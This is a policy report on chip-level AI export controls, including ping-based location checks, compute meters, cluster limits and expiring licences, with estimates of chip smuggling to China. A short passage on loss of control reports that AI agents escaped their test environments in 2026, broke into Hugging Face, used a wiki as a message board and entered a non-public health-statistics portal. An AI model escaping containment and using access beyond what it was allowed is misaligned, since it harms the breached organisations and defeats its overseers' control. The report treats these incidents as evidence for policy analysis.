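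Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

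So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that AI made no difference. The upper end of the range is more informative, because it makes a very large benefit to novices unlikely, at least with those models. But the trial doesn't show how much AI would help trained biologists, who are better at spotting a model's mistakes, or how much it would help with chemical weapons. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case, and models have improved a great deal since.

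Chip controls are a poor way to address this danger, however serious it is. The participants used Chromebooks to reach models in the developers' data centres, where a location check would have shown every chip where it should be. Developers can address the danger much more directly through their safety filters and their decisions about whom to serve.

Specialised models further weaken the case for chip controls. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, according to Sastry and colleagues. By the earlier figures for the H100, 100 chips could do that in less than six weeks. A dangerous biology model might need no more compute than that. In 2023 the US government set its reporting threshold for models trained on biological sequences at a thousandth of the one for other models. A chip control with a threshold that low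 would also catch a lot of harmless research. Sastry and colleagues accept that compute governance can't reliably cover such specialised models and that other policies will have to.

Hong and colleagues also supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to find. Governments can restrict access to these without regulating AI, for example by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders.

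### Training without oversight, and systems that escape control

Loss of control over AI became real in 2026, at least on a small scale. Parrack lists incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped their test environments. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used a German software wiki as a message board, and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of such activity. None of these incidents was catastrophic, but they show that a leading developer can fail to contain its own systems. Parrack worries more that AI that helps build its successors could improve faster than people can keep control of it.

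Training the most capable systems takes more chips than any other activity considered here, so controls on chips could have the most effect on training. However, the chips involved in the 2026 incidents belonged to or served an American company, which the US government can regulate directly, and the chips' location did not cause the incidents.

The case for chip-level controls is stronger when the danger is a secret project abroad. If a foreign company gathered tens of thousands of diverted chips, location checks might reveal a problem, and an operating licence might stop the project. But the developer could try to spread the work across many sites. Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that progress in distributed training would make large projects harder to identify.

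Renting computing power across many sites raises the same difficulty. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) calls cloud access a "path of least resistance" for restricted buyers. Cloud companies already meter their customers' use and can cut them off, so they are well placed to enforce a limit. But several members of Tang and Tran's expert group noted that if a developer could split a job across about ten clusters, the threshold for scrutiny might have to be ten times lower. Companies would then have to compare behaviour across accounts, and more universities and start-ups would face scrutiny. Other members replied that ordinary research uses so much less compute than frontier training that a well-chosen threshold could still affect few users.

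In early 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export-control law to cloud services. The bill would regulate the service, so it wouldn't require any changes to chips.

Controls on training are much less effective once the model exists. Someone who steals a finished model avoids the expense of training it, and Parrack cites a 2024 RAND study to support his view that the leading labs aren't on track to protect themselves against a hostile state. A system that copied itself out of a lab would also need only enough hardware to run on. Better security at the labs addresses both problems more directly than controls built into exported chips.

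### One label for several problems

Campaigners often group these dangers together. The Center for AI Safety's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* supports a bill to require location verification. Under "national security" it lists missile simulations, the surveillance of Uyghurs, American chips in Russian military equipment and smuggling to Iran, before discussing the AI race with China. Each of these may be a good reason for some policy, but location checks on AI chips would not address them all. The missile example concerns a company's chip software, which such a check would not have caught. The chips in Russian equipment may not have been AI chips, and a rule for data-centre processors would miss ordinary chips.

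The four dangers call for different measures in much the same way:

| Danger | How severe, on current evidence | How far it depends on large numbers of controlled chips | Controls that could touch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival state's military and intelligence use | Serious but gradual. Military demand for American chips is well documented, though its scale is unknown. | Low for running a few systems. High for training leading models and for using AI throughout an army. | Export licences and location checks against large diversions, and identity checks by cloud companies |
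| Cyberattacks | Serious now for weakly defended networks, and growing | Low once a capable model is downloadable. Chip shortages can delay the next one. | Safeguards on closed models, customer checks and faster software repair |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Possibly catastrophic. Help to novices was modest in mid-2025, and the trial leaves newer models and trained users open. | Very low | Model filters, limits on releasing dangerous biology models, screening of DNA orders and stronger public-health defences |
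| Training without oversight, including loss of control | Possibly catastrophic. Agents have escaped tests, with limited damage so far. | High for training a leading system, low once it has escaped or someone has stolen it | Inspection, licensing and better security at home. Location checks or operating licences for large projects abroad. |

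## How chip-level controls work and what privacy protection covers

The five main proposals for chip-level controls are ping-based location verification, records of how much compute a chip has used, limits on linking chips into large clusters, a requirement that several parties approve large training runs, and licences that expire. The list runs from controls that observe a chip to controls that disable it.

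*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how most of these controls would work, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates how ready they are. The ratings, from most to least ready, are "currently deployable", "near-term" (engineers could build the control without new research), "requires R&D" (it looks plausible, but nobody has a working prototype) and "speculative" (there is no clear way to build it yet).

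All five depend on digital signatures. The signer uses a private key, which is a secret number, to sign a message. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who signed the message and whether anyone has altered it. The controls that observe and the controls that restrict differ in power largely because of who holds the private key. In the controls that observe, the key is inside the chip, which signs the reports it sends out, while in the controls that restrict, a company or a regulator holds the key and signs the permissions sent to the chip.

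### Ping-based location verification

In the ping check, a trusted "landmark" server sends the chip a challenge. The chip signs it and sends it back, and the server uses the time taken to calculate the chip's maximum distance from the server.

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explains the conversion. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. A round trip covers the distance twice, so only half the time counts:

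maximum distance = 200 km × (round trip in milliseconds ÷ 2)

A ten-millisecond round trip therefore puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometres. The safer limit for an inspector is the 1,500 kilometres given earlier, which assumes the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond.

Suppose a chip is licensed for Malaysia and a server in Kuala Lumpur checks its location. The nearest large part of China is the island of Hainan, about 1,900 kilometres from the server, so a ten-millisecond reply rules it out at either speed. But that reply doesn't show that the chip is in Malaysia, because Singapore is only about 300 kilometres away and ruling it out would take a reply within two milliseconds. Similarly, a server in Seoul would need a reply within four milliseconds to rule out the Chinese city of Qingdao, about 600 kilometres away.

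A slow reply doesn't show how far away a chip is. If the Malaysian chip took 30 milliseconds to reply, it could be up to 4,500 kilometres away, a range that includes Shenzhen, or it could be in the next street on a congested network. Internet traffic also often takes a roundabout path. In an example from IAPS, a message from Moscow to New York went through Stockholm and Munich and travelled 11,050 kilometres instead of 7,500.

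Some honest customers will therefore fail the check. IAPS tried the vacuum limit on real network timings and judged that chips fairly close to a server would often reply too slowly to prove they were nearby, perhaps in more than half of cases. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume a chip is in a forbidden place if its replies can't rule that out. That seems reasonable only if honest customers have a fair chance of passing. The operator can improve customers' chances by pinging repeatedly and keeping the fastest reply, since congestion only adds time, or by putting servers closer to the data centres.

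Using several servers narrows the area, because the chip must be where their circles overlap. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimates the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. IAPS cites an algorithm with a median error below ten kilometres, though only with excellent server coverage. Either level of accuracy is easily enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which building it is in. GPS is more precise, but its signals are easy to fake and, as Transformer notes, too weak to pass through a data centre's walls.

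Location checks are the closest of the five to everyday use. Ansari rates the software version "near-term" and says a version with strong protection against tampering still requires R&D. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, says developers have already demonstrated ping checks on Nvidia's H100. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called a proposed tracking requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

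On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" companies outside the United States, which specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Nvidia gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News. Customers can use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, but O'Gara and colleagues point out that the largest data centres under construction will each hold several times that many.

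Much of a "chip-level" control can be ordinary software, as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence shows. Nvidia describes a small program that runs on the server beside the chips and can't change the server's settings. The chip signs measurements of its state, and an Nvidia service compares them with expected values and returns a pass or fail. This integrity check works on the two newest generations of chips but not on the H100. Nvidia's description doesn't explain how the tool establishes location. While the service was in development, Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location* reported that the location check would be optional and would compare ping times with expected values.

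Nvidia would thus be checking its own customers, and it may lose sales if it finds that they have diverted chips. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers instead. It describes ping checks, with physical inspections to follow up leads, as the most feasible way to verify location. It also recommends that one body know where each chip is meant to be, even after the chip has changed hands several times. That requires a register of chips and owners, because an inspector can't interpret a measured distance without knowing where the chip should be.

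### Records of how much compute a chip has used

A chip could also carry a meter that counts its work, for example in clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor. Ideally, the meter would be inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the processor that even the chip's owner can't read or alter. The chip would periodically sign the total with its private key, and a regulator who already had the matching public key could confirm that the figure came from that chip.

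Chip-level records are meant to check what developers tell governments about their training runs. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and Ansari points out that regulators still rely on developers' own figures. An H100 running at 30% of its top speed performs about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so 10,000 of them would take about 39 days to reach 10²⁵. No single chip's record would stand out, so the regulator would have to add up all 10,000 records and also be sure that the developer hadn't left out other chips.

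A total doesn't show what the work was for, either. Software can distinguish AI training from other computing by patterns in power use and data traffic. Ansari cites classifiers that did this with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested them on users who disguise their work. More ambitious designs would let a developer prove that it ran a particular safety test or left out a prohibited dataset.

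The H100 already has counters for operations, memory traffic and power, but engineers designed them for debugging. Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a meter that has to withstand an owner who doesn't want to be metered, so on-chip metering for governance "requires R&D". Another obstacle has been confirming the state of many chips at once, which a leading training run would need across thousands of chips. Ansari writes that the sealed environments on AI chips don't yet support work spread over several chips, but this may already be out of date, since Intel lists multi-chip verification for Nvidia's H100 and B200.

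Ansari rates the usage records that cloud companies already keep for billing as "currently deployable". A regulator could use them to get much of the same information about customers who rent chips, without changing the hardware, but they don't cover companies that own their chips.

### Limits on linking chips into large clusters

Chips that train a leading model together must constantly exchange results at very high speed. A control on the connections between chips could therefore prevent large training runs while leaving every chip working.

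In the simplest design, the "fixed set", the manufacturer assembles chips into a group that communicates at full speed internally but only slowly with anything outside. Ansari describes one proposal, which grew out of a BIS request for comment, that would keep outside traffic below one gigabyte per second. The fastest links between H100s carry up to 900 gigabytes per second. A university could run experiments on one such group, but a company that bought a thousand groups would find it very hard to combine them into one machine.

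The alternative is an adjustable cap on how many other chips each chip can exchange data with. Each chip checks the identity of the others before exchanging data and refuses any beyond the cap. A regulator or other trusted body can change the cap by sending a signed message. In CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), the exporter would update the settings so that policy could keep up with changes in how developers train models.

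The fixed set is less practical, because chips in large clusters regularly fail and the owner has to replace them, and a group size that suits today's models may be wrong in three years. The adjustable cap avoids these problems, but it lets someone tighten the limit after the sale, which the fixed set protects the buyer against.

Both designs are a long way from use. Ansari classifies limits inside the chip as "speculative" and limits in the surrounding network equipment as "near-term". Start-ups have already trained models with up to ten billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are small by current standards, but this progress makes slow connections less of an obstacle. Ansari also found no published analysis of which speed limit would prevent frontier training without disrupting legitimate supercomputing, so legislators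 can't yet know what limit to set.

### Approval of large training runs by several parties

Several researchers, including Sastry and colleagues, have suggested that a very large training run should start only after several parties have signed a request for it. The chips would check the signatures and would not start the run if any required one were missing. The proposal is modeled on the "two-person rule" for launching nuclear weapons, under which nobody can act alone.

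The protection this gives depends on how many signatures the rule requires. Suppose five governments hold keys. If all five must sign, any one of them can block every large run in the world, including runs by its rivals. If any three are enough, no single government can block a run, but three allies can approve their own projects and refuse everyone else's.

The default matters just as much, because when chips need signatures to run, a government that fails to reply has in effect refused. Chips could instead run normally unless several governments agreed to stop them, so a failure to reply would leave them running. Ansari notes that people have proposed such arrangements for remote shut-off but haven't designed them in detail.

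Ansari rates multi-party approval "speculative" because no prototype exists. Nobody has settled who would choose the signatories, how they would look after their keys or what would happen if a signatory stopped responding. The chips would also need a reliable way to recognise a large run, so the scheme depends on compute records and cluster limits that don't exist yet either.

### Licences that expire unless someone renews them

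A variant of CNAS's operating licence, called "offline licensing", works like prepaid electricity, since the chip uses up its licence by working. As O'Gara and colleagues describe it, the process has four steps:

1. The licence provider writes a licence for one particular chip and a set amount of work, gives it a serial number and signs it with a private key.
2. The chip checks the signature with a public key that its maker stored in unalterable memory, and rejects any licence it has already used.
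3. A meter counts the chip's work against the licence.
4. When the licence runs out, the chip stops or slows down until it receives a new one.

In a version by researchers at RAND, which Ansari summarises, a chip without a licence falls to 1% of its normal performance.

The size of each licence determines how quickly the provider can stop a diverted chip. A licence for 10²¹ operations would last an H100 about 39 days at the rate assumed earlier. If the provider discovered on the second day that someone had diverted the chip, it would have to wait up to 37 more days for the chip to stop. A licence a tenth of that size would cut the wait to less than four days, but every honest customer would need a renewal twice a week, and a failure at the provider could halt thousands of machines within days. O'Gara and colleagues leave the right size open.

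The extra circuitry can be small. In a design by James Petrie, a compute-security specialist, thousands of small blocks spread across the chip each check the licence and control an essential part of the chip. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

The harder part is securing the chip against an owner who has physical access to it. Intel already sells licences that unlock processor features, through a product called Intel On Demand, but a paying customer has little reason to attack it. Ansari rates licences on AI chips as "requires R&D". CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the necessary security, and Ansari cites an estimate that it would take four more years for enough of the new chips to be in use.

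CNAS suggests starting sooner with a weaker version. A software update could add a basic licence to chips bound for countries where diversion is likely. Later chips could be "tamper-evident", meaning that interference leaves lasting marks that an inspector can find, and designers could work towards chips that resist tampering altogether. Ansari thinks tamper-evidence is the right standard even for treaties, by analogy with nuclear inspections. Tamper-evidence would still require someone to inspect the chips, which a hostile owner may not allow.

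### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Petrie and colleagues have also proposed a general-purpose design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG). It would put a second processor, the "guarantee processor", beside the AI chip in a protective enclosure. According to Ansari, all instructions and data going to or from the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could count operations, confirm location, record which data the developer used in training, or demand a licence.

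FlexHEG is flexible because the parties could agree on new rules after the chips are in use. Two rival countries might first agree to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and later to prohibit runs above 10²⁷. They would sign the new rule together and send it to the guarantee processors, without replacing the chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest that new rules require approval from all or a majority of a defined group of governments. They also recommend open-source designs, so that each side can inspect what the other has built.

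Petrie and colleagues are confident that "some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", but they expect early versions to compromise on security and on the complexity of the rules. Strong physical security could take several years to develop. Ansari rates the design "requires R&D". He also says that it has a single point of failure and that nobody has published an estimate of how much it would slow the AI chip.

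False alarms could be expensive too. If the enclosure detected an intrusion, it would erase its secrets and might disable the chip permanently. If each chip produced one false alarm per century, an owner of 100,000 chips would still have about three a day.

### From observing to disabling

The table ranks the five controls by how much each could do to a user. It leaves out FlexHEG, which could do any of these jobs depending on its rules. The readiness ratings come from Ansari.

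| Control | What goes in | What comes out | Who holds the keys | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ping-based location verification | A challenge from a landmark server | A signed reply, whose timing gives a maximum distance | The chip holds the signing key, and its maker vouches for it | Near-term in software. Strong tamper resistance requires R&D. |
| 2. Compute records | Readings from a meter | A signed total of work done | As for location verification | Requires R&D on the chip. Cloud billing records are already usable. |
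| 3. Cluster limits | A cap on connections, set at the factory or later | Chips that work normally but can't join a larger group | The maker, the exporter or a regulator | Speculative inside the chip. Near-term in network equipment. |
| 4. Multi-party approval | Signatures from the agreed parties | Permission to start a large run | Several governments or other bodies | Speculative |
| 5. Expiring licences | A signed licence for one chip | A chip that works until the licence runs out | The maker or a regulator | Requires R&D |

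Expiring licences come last because they can stop any kind of work, while multi-party approval affects only large training runs. A regulator who wants something soon has little choice but to start with monitoring controls. Ansari similarly argues that the most useful mechanisms for treaties are also the least mature.

The ranking applies only while the controls stay separate. IAPS describes "region locking", in which a chip stops working or loses some of its abilities if nobody can verify its location. This combines a location check with a remote shut-off. A slow network could then close down a legitimate business instead of just prompting a question from an inspector. Readers of a location-verification proposal should therefore check what happens when a chip fails to prove where it is.

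### What privacy protection can do

Privacy protection limits what the people running a control learn about the user. One method is to reduce each report to a yes or no. A landmark system could report to the government only whether a chip was confirmed to be outside the restricted countries, much as Nvidia's integrity check returns a pass or a fail.

The chip's owner or an independent operator could also keep the timings used to locate the chip, and officials would see them only if the chip failed the location check. IAPS similarly describes location verification as a way for owners to make claims that others can verify, with no "invasive, unilateral monitoring". Officials would have to trust whoever held the records, so they would probably want the right to audit those records.

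Compute records are more sensitive than a ping because they concern the work itself. Sealed environments are meant to let a developer prove one fact about a model, such as a safety test result, without handing over the model or its data. In another proposal that Ansari reviews, the developer and the inspector would run the checks on a separate computer cluster that both trust.

These methods answer a serious objection, that location verification resembles the Clipper chip. The US government promoted this encryption device in the 1990s, and it had a built-in way for officials to read private communications. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) reports that critics have made the comparison. CNAS also makes it, and contrasts the Clipper chip with the security module in Apple's iPhones, which protects customers' data while preventing unauthorised software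 from running. The comparison is unfair on the question of access to communications, because a well-designed ping check gives officials nothing to read.

However, real systems may collect more than they need. Fleet Intelligence continuously sends Nvidia data on power, temperature, errors and how heavily each chip is working. Customers can inspect the program's source code to see exactly what it collects, and the data is useful for maintenance. But researchers have used power use and chip activity, among other signals, to recognise AI training. A customer who accepts the tool to prove a chip's location also gives Nvidia a fairly detailed picture of its own business.

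Even yes-or-no answers can reveal roughly how much computing a company has used if officials can choose a new threshold for each question. An official could ask whether the company had used more than 10²⁴ operations, then more than 10²⁵, and so on. If each answer halves the remaining range, ten questions narrow it about a thousandfold. The protection works only if the rule fixes the questions in advance and limits how often officials can ask them.

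### What privacy protection leaves untouched

Perfect secrecy for the user would not determine who writes the rule that the chip applies. In a location check, the rule is a list of permitted or forbidden countries. If the US government added a country to the forbidden list, chips there would start failing the check, even though they hadn't moved and nobody had learned anything new about their owners. Similarly, a chip with a cluster limit enforces whatever number it receives, and encryption does not affect whether that number is sensible.

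Privacy protection doesn't determine who can change the rule, either. CNAS proposes a security module that blocks a chip unless its built-in software is up to date. This is good security practice because owners have to install fixes for known flaws, but it also means they can't refuse an update that adds a new restriction. Whoever signs the updates could therefore turn a device that reports into one that disables, provided the hardware allows it. CNAS presents this adaptability as an advantage, noting that once governments have mandated the features, "they need not be used immediately", but a buyer might reasonably worry about it.

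Vipra's objection rests on the third power, which is to refuse a user's next licence whatever privacy protection is in place. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that regulators with too much power to restrict chips could hinder legitimate business and infringe on personal freedom. They suggest research into licences that several parties issue together.

Other safeguards can limit these powers. A rule set permanently at the factory can't be expanded later, shared keys prevent one government from acting alone, and a chip with no shutdown mechanism can't be ordered to shut down. Open-source code lets outsiders see the rule but gives them no say in it. None of these safeguards is a privacy measure, and a proposal can include every privacy protection described above without including any of them.

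Strong privacy can even make a refusal harder to challenge. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia fails its location check because of a congested network. The government sees only that the check failed, and the company can offer only its word that the chips are there. To clear its name, the company would probably have to let inspectors examine its machines and records, which would reveal much more than the location check did.

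## What location checks add to the enforcement of export controls

A location check should be judged only by what it adds to the work that customs officers, investigators and exporters already do. The diversion of chips to China is the best test case because researchers, journalists and prosecutors have all examined it. Even a check that is good at finding diverted chips may not prevent much diversion, and preventing a fair amount of diversion may not make anyone noticeably safer.

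### How many chips reach China illegally

Nobody has counted the restricted chips in China, but Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers brought in more than 450,000 in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a similar central estimate of 466,000. Many of these chips are more powerful than the H100, so Epoch AI puts their combined computing power as equal to that of 660,000 H100s, or roughly a third of all the AI compute in China at the end of 2025.

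Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China from the supply side and the demand side, then combined the results. For the supply-side estimate, it started with the diversions that prosecutors and journalists have alleged, about 157,000 chips, then adjusted down for allegations that may be false and up for undetected smuggling. For the demand-side estimate, it multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (204 to 12,000), then added a share for buyers who avoid dealers. The first method gives the equivalent of about 530,000 H100s, and the second about 700,000.

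Both figures depend heavily on a guess about how much diversion has been detected. Epoch AI assumes about a quarter, partly because that is the detection rate for tax evasion, and it allows for a range of 10% to 80%. The listed cases amount to about 282,000 H100s. If every allegation were true, the total would be about 350,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 2.8 million at a rate of 10%.

Other researchers have arrived at similar numbers:

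| Estimate | Period | Central estimate (chips) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 17,000 to 772,000 |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 | 191,000 to 1.01 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 | 211,000 to 1.09 million |

The three estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. ChinaTalk based its 2025 figure on CNAS's, and Epoch AI took much of its model of the dealers from CNAS, so a mistake by CNAS could affect all three.

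Customs data provide more independent evidence. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Smuggling would produce this pattern. A smuggler has to deceive Malaysian officials but has little reason to deceive Chinese ones, because selling these chips is legal in China. Epoch AI's figures for the largest smuggling case imply a price of about $31,000 per chip, and at that price the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 chips.

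Such gaps can have innocent causes. Importing countries often record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where the goods are going next, so a server that went from Malaysia to China through a third country might appear only in the Chinese figures. A sixfold difference is a lot to explain that way, but we can't tell from the totals which chips, if any, were inside the servers.

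In *Covert Compute*, a report for the research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025, in addition to the purchases by Chinese universities described earlier. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, or an average of $268,000 each, enough to buy eight or nine chips at the price above. Kondi counted only chips that the available records name explicitly, so the true volume is almost certainly larger, and the records are better evidence of the chips' routes than of their number.

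### Fake servers and missing chips

Two cases account for about 90% of the computing power on Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. In the larger case, US authorities arrested Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, on 19 March 2026. According to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, prosecutors accuse him and two colleagues of diverting Nvidia servers to China through Taiwan and South-East Asia in 2024 and 2025, using forged documents and dummy equipment to pass audits.

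The $2.5 billion usually quoted for this case is the value of the servers that went to a front company. Epoch AI points out that prosecutors explicitly trace only $510 million worth to China, in April and May 2025, although they also say most of the company's servers ended up there. Epoch AI therefore says that anywhere from half to all of the $2.5 billion worth may have reached China.

The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. Bloomberg reported that these imports contained at least 136,000 chips, but that Nvidia found servers for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so may be in China or in a warehouse that nobody has inspected.

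Chip sellers have often known who paid without knowing where the chips went. Caro (2026), in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, notes that customers billed in Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in its 2025 financial year, while shipments there accounted for under 2%. In May 2025 Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". McGuire, in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, reports that senators also pressed him for numbers.

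Location checks could have helped in both cases. A dummy server can fool an auditor who walks past it, but it contains no chip and so can't sign a reply. If Megaspeed's chips had been registered and required to reply every week, it would have been hard to overlook 50,000 that failed to do so.

### CSET's comparison of the methods

The most thorough study of location checks is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. Feldgoise explained it to Tavenner in October 2026. The study covers five families of methods:

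- physical inspections, in which someone visits the data centre;
- mail-in inspections, in which the owner sends chips to an inspector;
- video inspections;
- inventory management tools, which are software for keeping track of equipment;
- geolocation, which uses satellite signals, the layout of the networks around a chip, or pings.

CSET judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The other methods all fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. Avellar warns in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a 2026 IAPS report, that an owner could stage a video tour or use AI to fake one, which shows why security matters. CSET recommends that BIS initially accept any method that meets all four criteria.

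The CSET team then compared the two remaining methods, physical inspections and pings, on cost. They simulated more than 10 million scenarios and calculated each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would be expected to find. In every scenario, pings were expected to find at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections.

Inspectors who check a random sample of chips can easily miss a small diversion. If the owner of a data centre with 10,000 chips has diverted 500, an inspector who looks for 50 chosen at random has a 92% chance of finding at least one missing. If the owner has diverted only 50, the chance falls to 22%. The inspector can look for more chips, but each takes time, whereas a server can ping all 10,000 every day at almost no extra cost.

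The 10 million simulated scenarios make the result robust to the assumptions that CSET varied, but no regulator has yet used such a system against real smugglers. The cost comparison covers only pings and inspections, so hiring investigators or paying informants could be a better use of money than pings, even if pings beat inspections in every scenario.

Feldgoise says that pings have "serious limitations" and that they would deter some smugglers, though exactly how many is "unknowable". He also says that no enforcement could stop smuggling completely, and that the realistic aim is to find and break up large smuggling rings.

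### How smugglers could get round a ping

The easiest way to avoid a location check is to disconnect the chip from the internet. The server then gets no reply, which is suspicious but proves little, because chips also stop replying when they break, go into storage or run in data centres that are deliberately kept offline. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for mandatory location checks, accepts that offline data centres would need another method, such as on-site audits.

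Avellar points out that pings also offer limited visibility during shipping and warehousing, when a reseller can most easily send chips somewhere else. The regulator would notice the diversion only when the chips failed to come online on schedule, perhaps months later.

A more sophisticated smuggler could copy the chip's identity. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its private key. The smuggler could then put the key on an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur, which would sign every challenge promptly while the chip ran in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by fingerprints of their hardware instead of by stored keys. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

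Such tricks are worthwhile only if the profit from smuggling exceeds their cost. Epoch AI says that smuggled chips may sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. On a $31,000 chip, the markup would be roughly $15,000 to $31,000, so a ring that sold 10,000 chips could take in at least $150 million more than it paid. It could afford to spend $10 million on a software trick that worked on every chip. But if it had to open each chip in a laboratory at a cost of $20,000, it would lose money on many sales. Strong physical security therefore does much to deter smugglers, even if no design is unbreakable.

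### What the checks would cost

IAPS estimated that a software-only ping system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. That is about the price of 32 chips at the per-chip price used above. Even if the estimate were ten times too low, the system would cost less than half a percent of the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case.

Following up the results is likely to cost more than running the checks. Suppose a register covers 1 million chips, of which smugglers have diverted 20,000, and the check flags all the diverted chips along with 5% of the others. BIS would have 69,000 flagged chips, 49,000 of them belonging to honest customers. If the flags led BIS to visit 200 sites a year at $25,000 each, the visits would cost $5 million a year, many times more than the pings.

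Those flags would still be valuable. In this example, 2% of chips picked at random would turn out to be diverted, compared with 29% of flagged chips. Reuters quotes Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, as saying that BIS currently "has no idea which chips they should be targeting" once they are overseas. Sorting chips even roughly into probably legitimate and possibly diverted would be a real improvement.

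Location checks might also save money if they replaced broader restrictions. IAPS argues that better technology against diversion could reduce the need for export bans or licence requirements that cover whole countries. Such restrictions can be expensive even before they take effect. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reported on 13 November that the prospect of American controls was threatening Malaysia's data-centre industry, and banking executives said that about half of financing deals for upcoming projects had stalled. Days later BIS imposed its licence requirement on Malaysia and four other countries. Honest Malaysian companies would gain much more than the checks cost if reliable location checks persuaded BIS to exempt customers who passed them, but they would bear the burden of both if BIS added the checks and kept the licences.

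### Other ways to catch smugglers

#### More staff and better data at BIS

Transformer blames BIS's very limited resources for its failure to stop smuggling. The administration has requested $450 million for the agency in the 2027 financial year, but Avellar doubts that this would fully make up the shortfall, and also criticises the agency's outdated technology. Investigators cost far more than a ping system, but they can work on every kind of controlled export, and a ping system needs them anyway, because someone has to investigate the chips it flags.

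Investigators could do some of the necessary work from records alone. Juniewicz found the Malaysian discrepancy by comparing two countries' trade figures, and Kondi worked from government, trade and corporate records. A better-equipped BIS could do both routinely. CNAS (2025) recommends that BIS use its existing powers to require notice whenever controlled chips are exported, re-exported or sold to a new owner. That would supply much of the register that any location check needs, so it seems a sensible measure whether or not location checks are adopted.

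#### Surprise inspections and tracked shipments

The dummy equipment in the Super Micro case is a good argument for unannounced inspections. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, objects that the bill mentions only "periodic" audits. Owners who know the date can move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. The objection is sound, and inspectors could also power up a random sample of servers to check that the chips identify themselves correctly.

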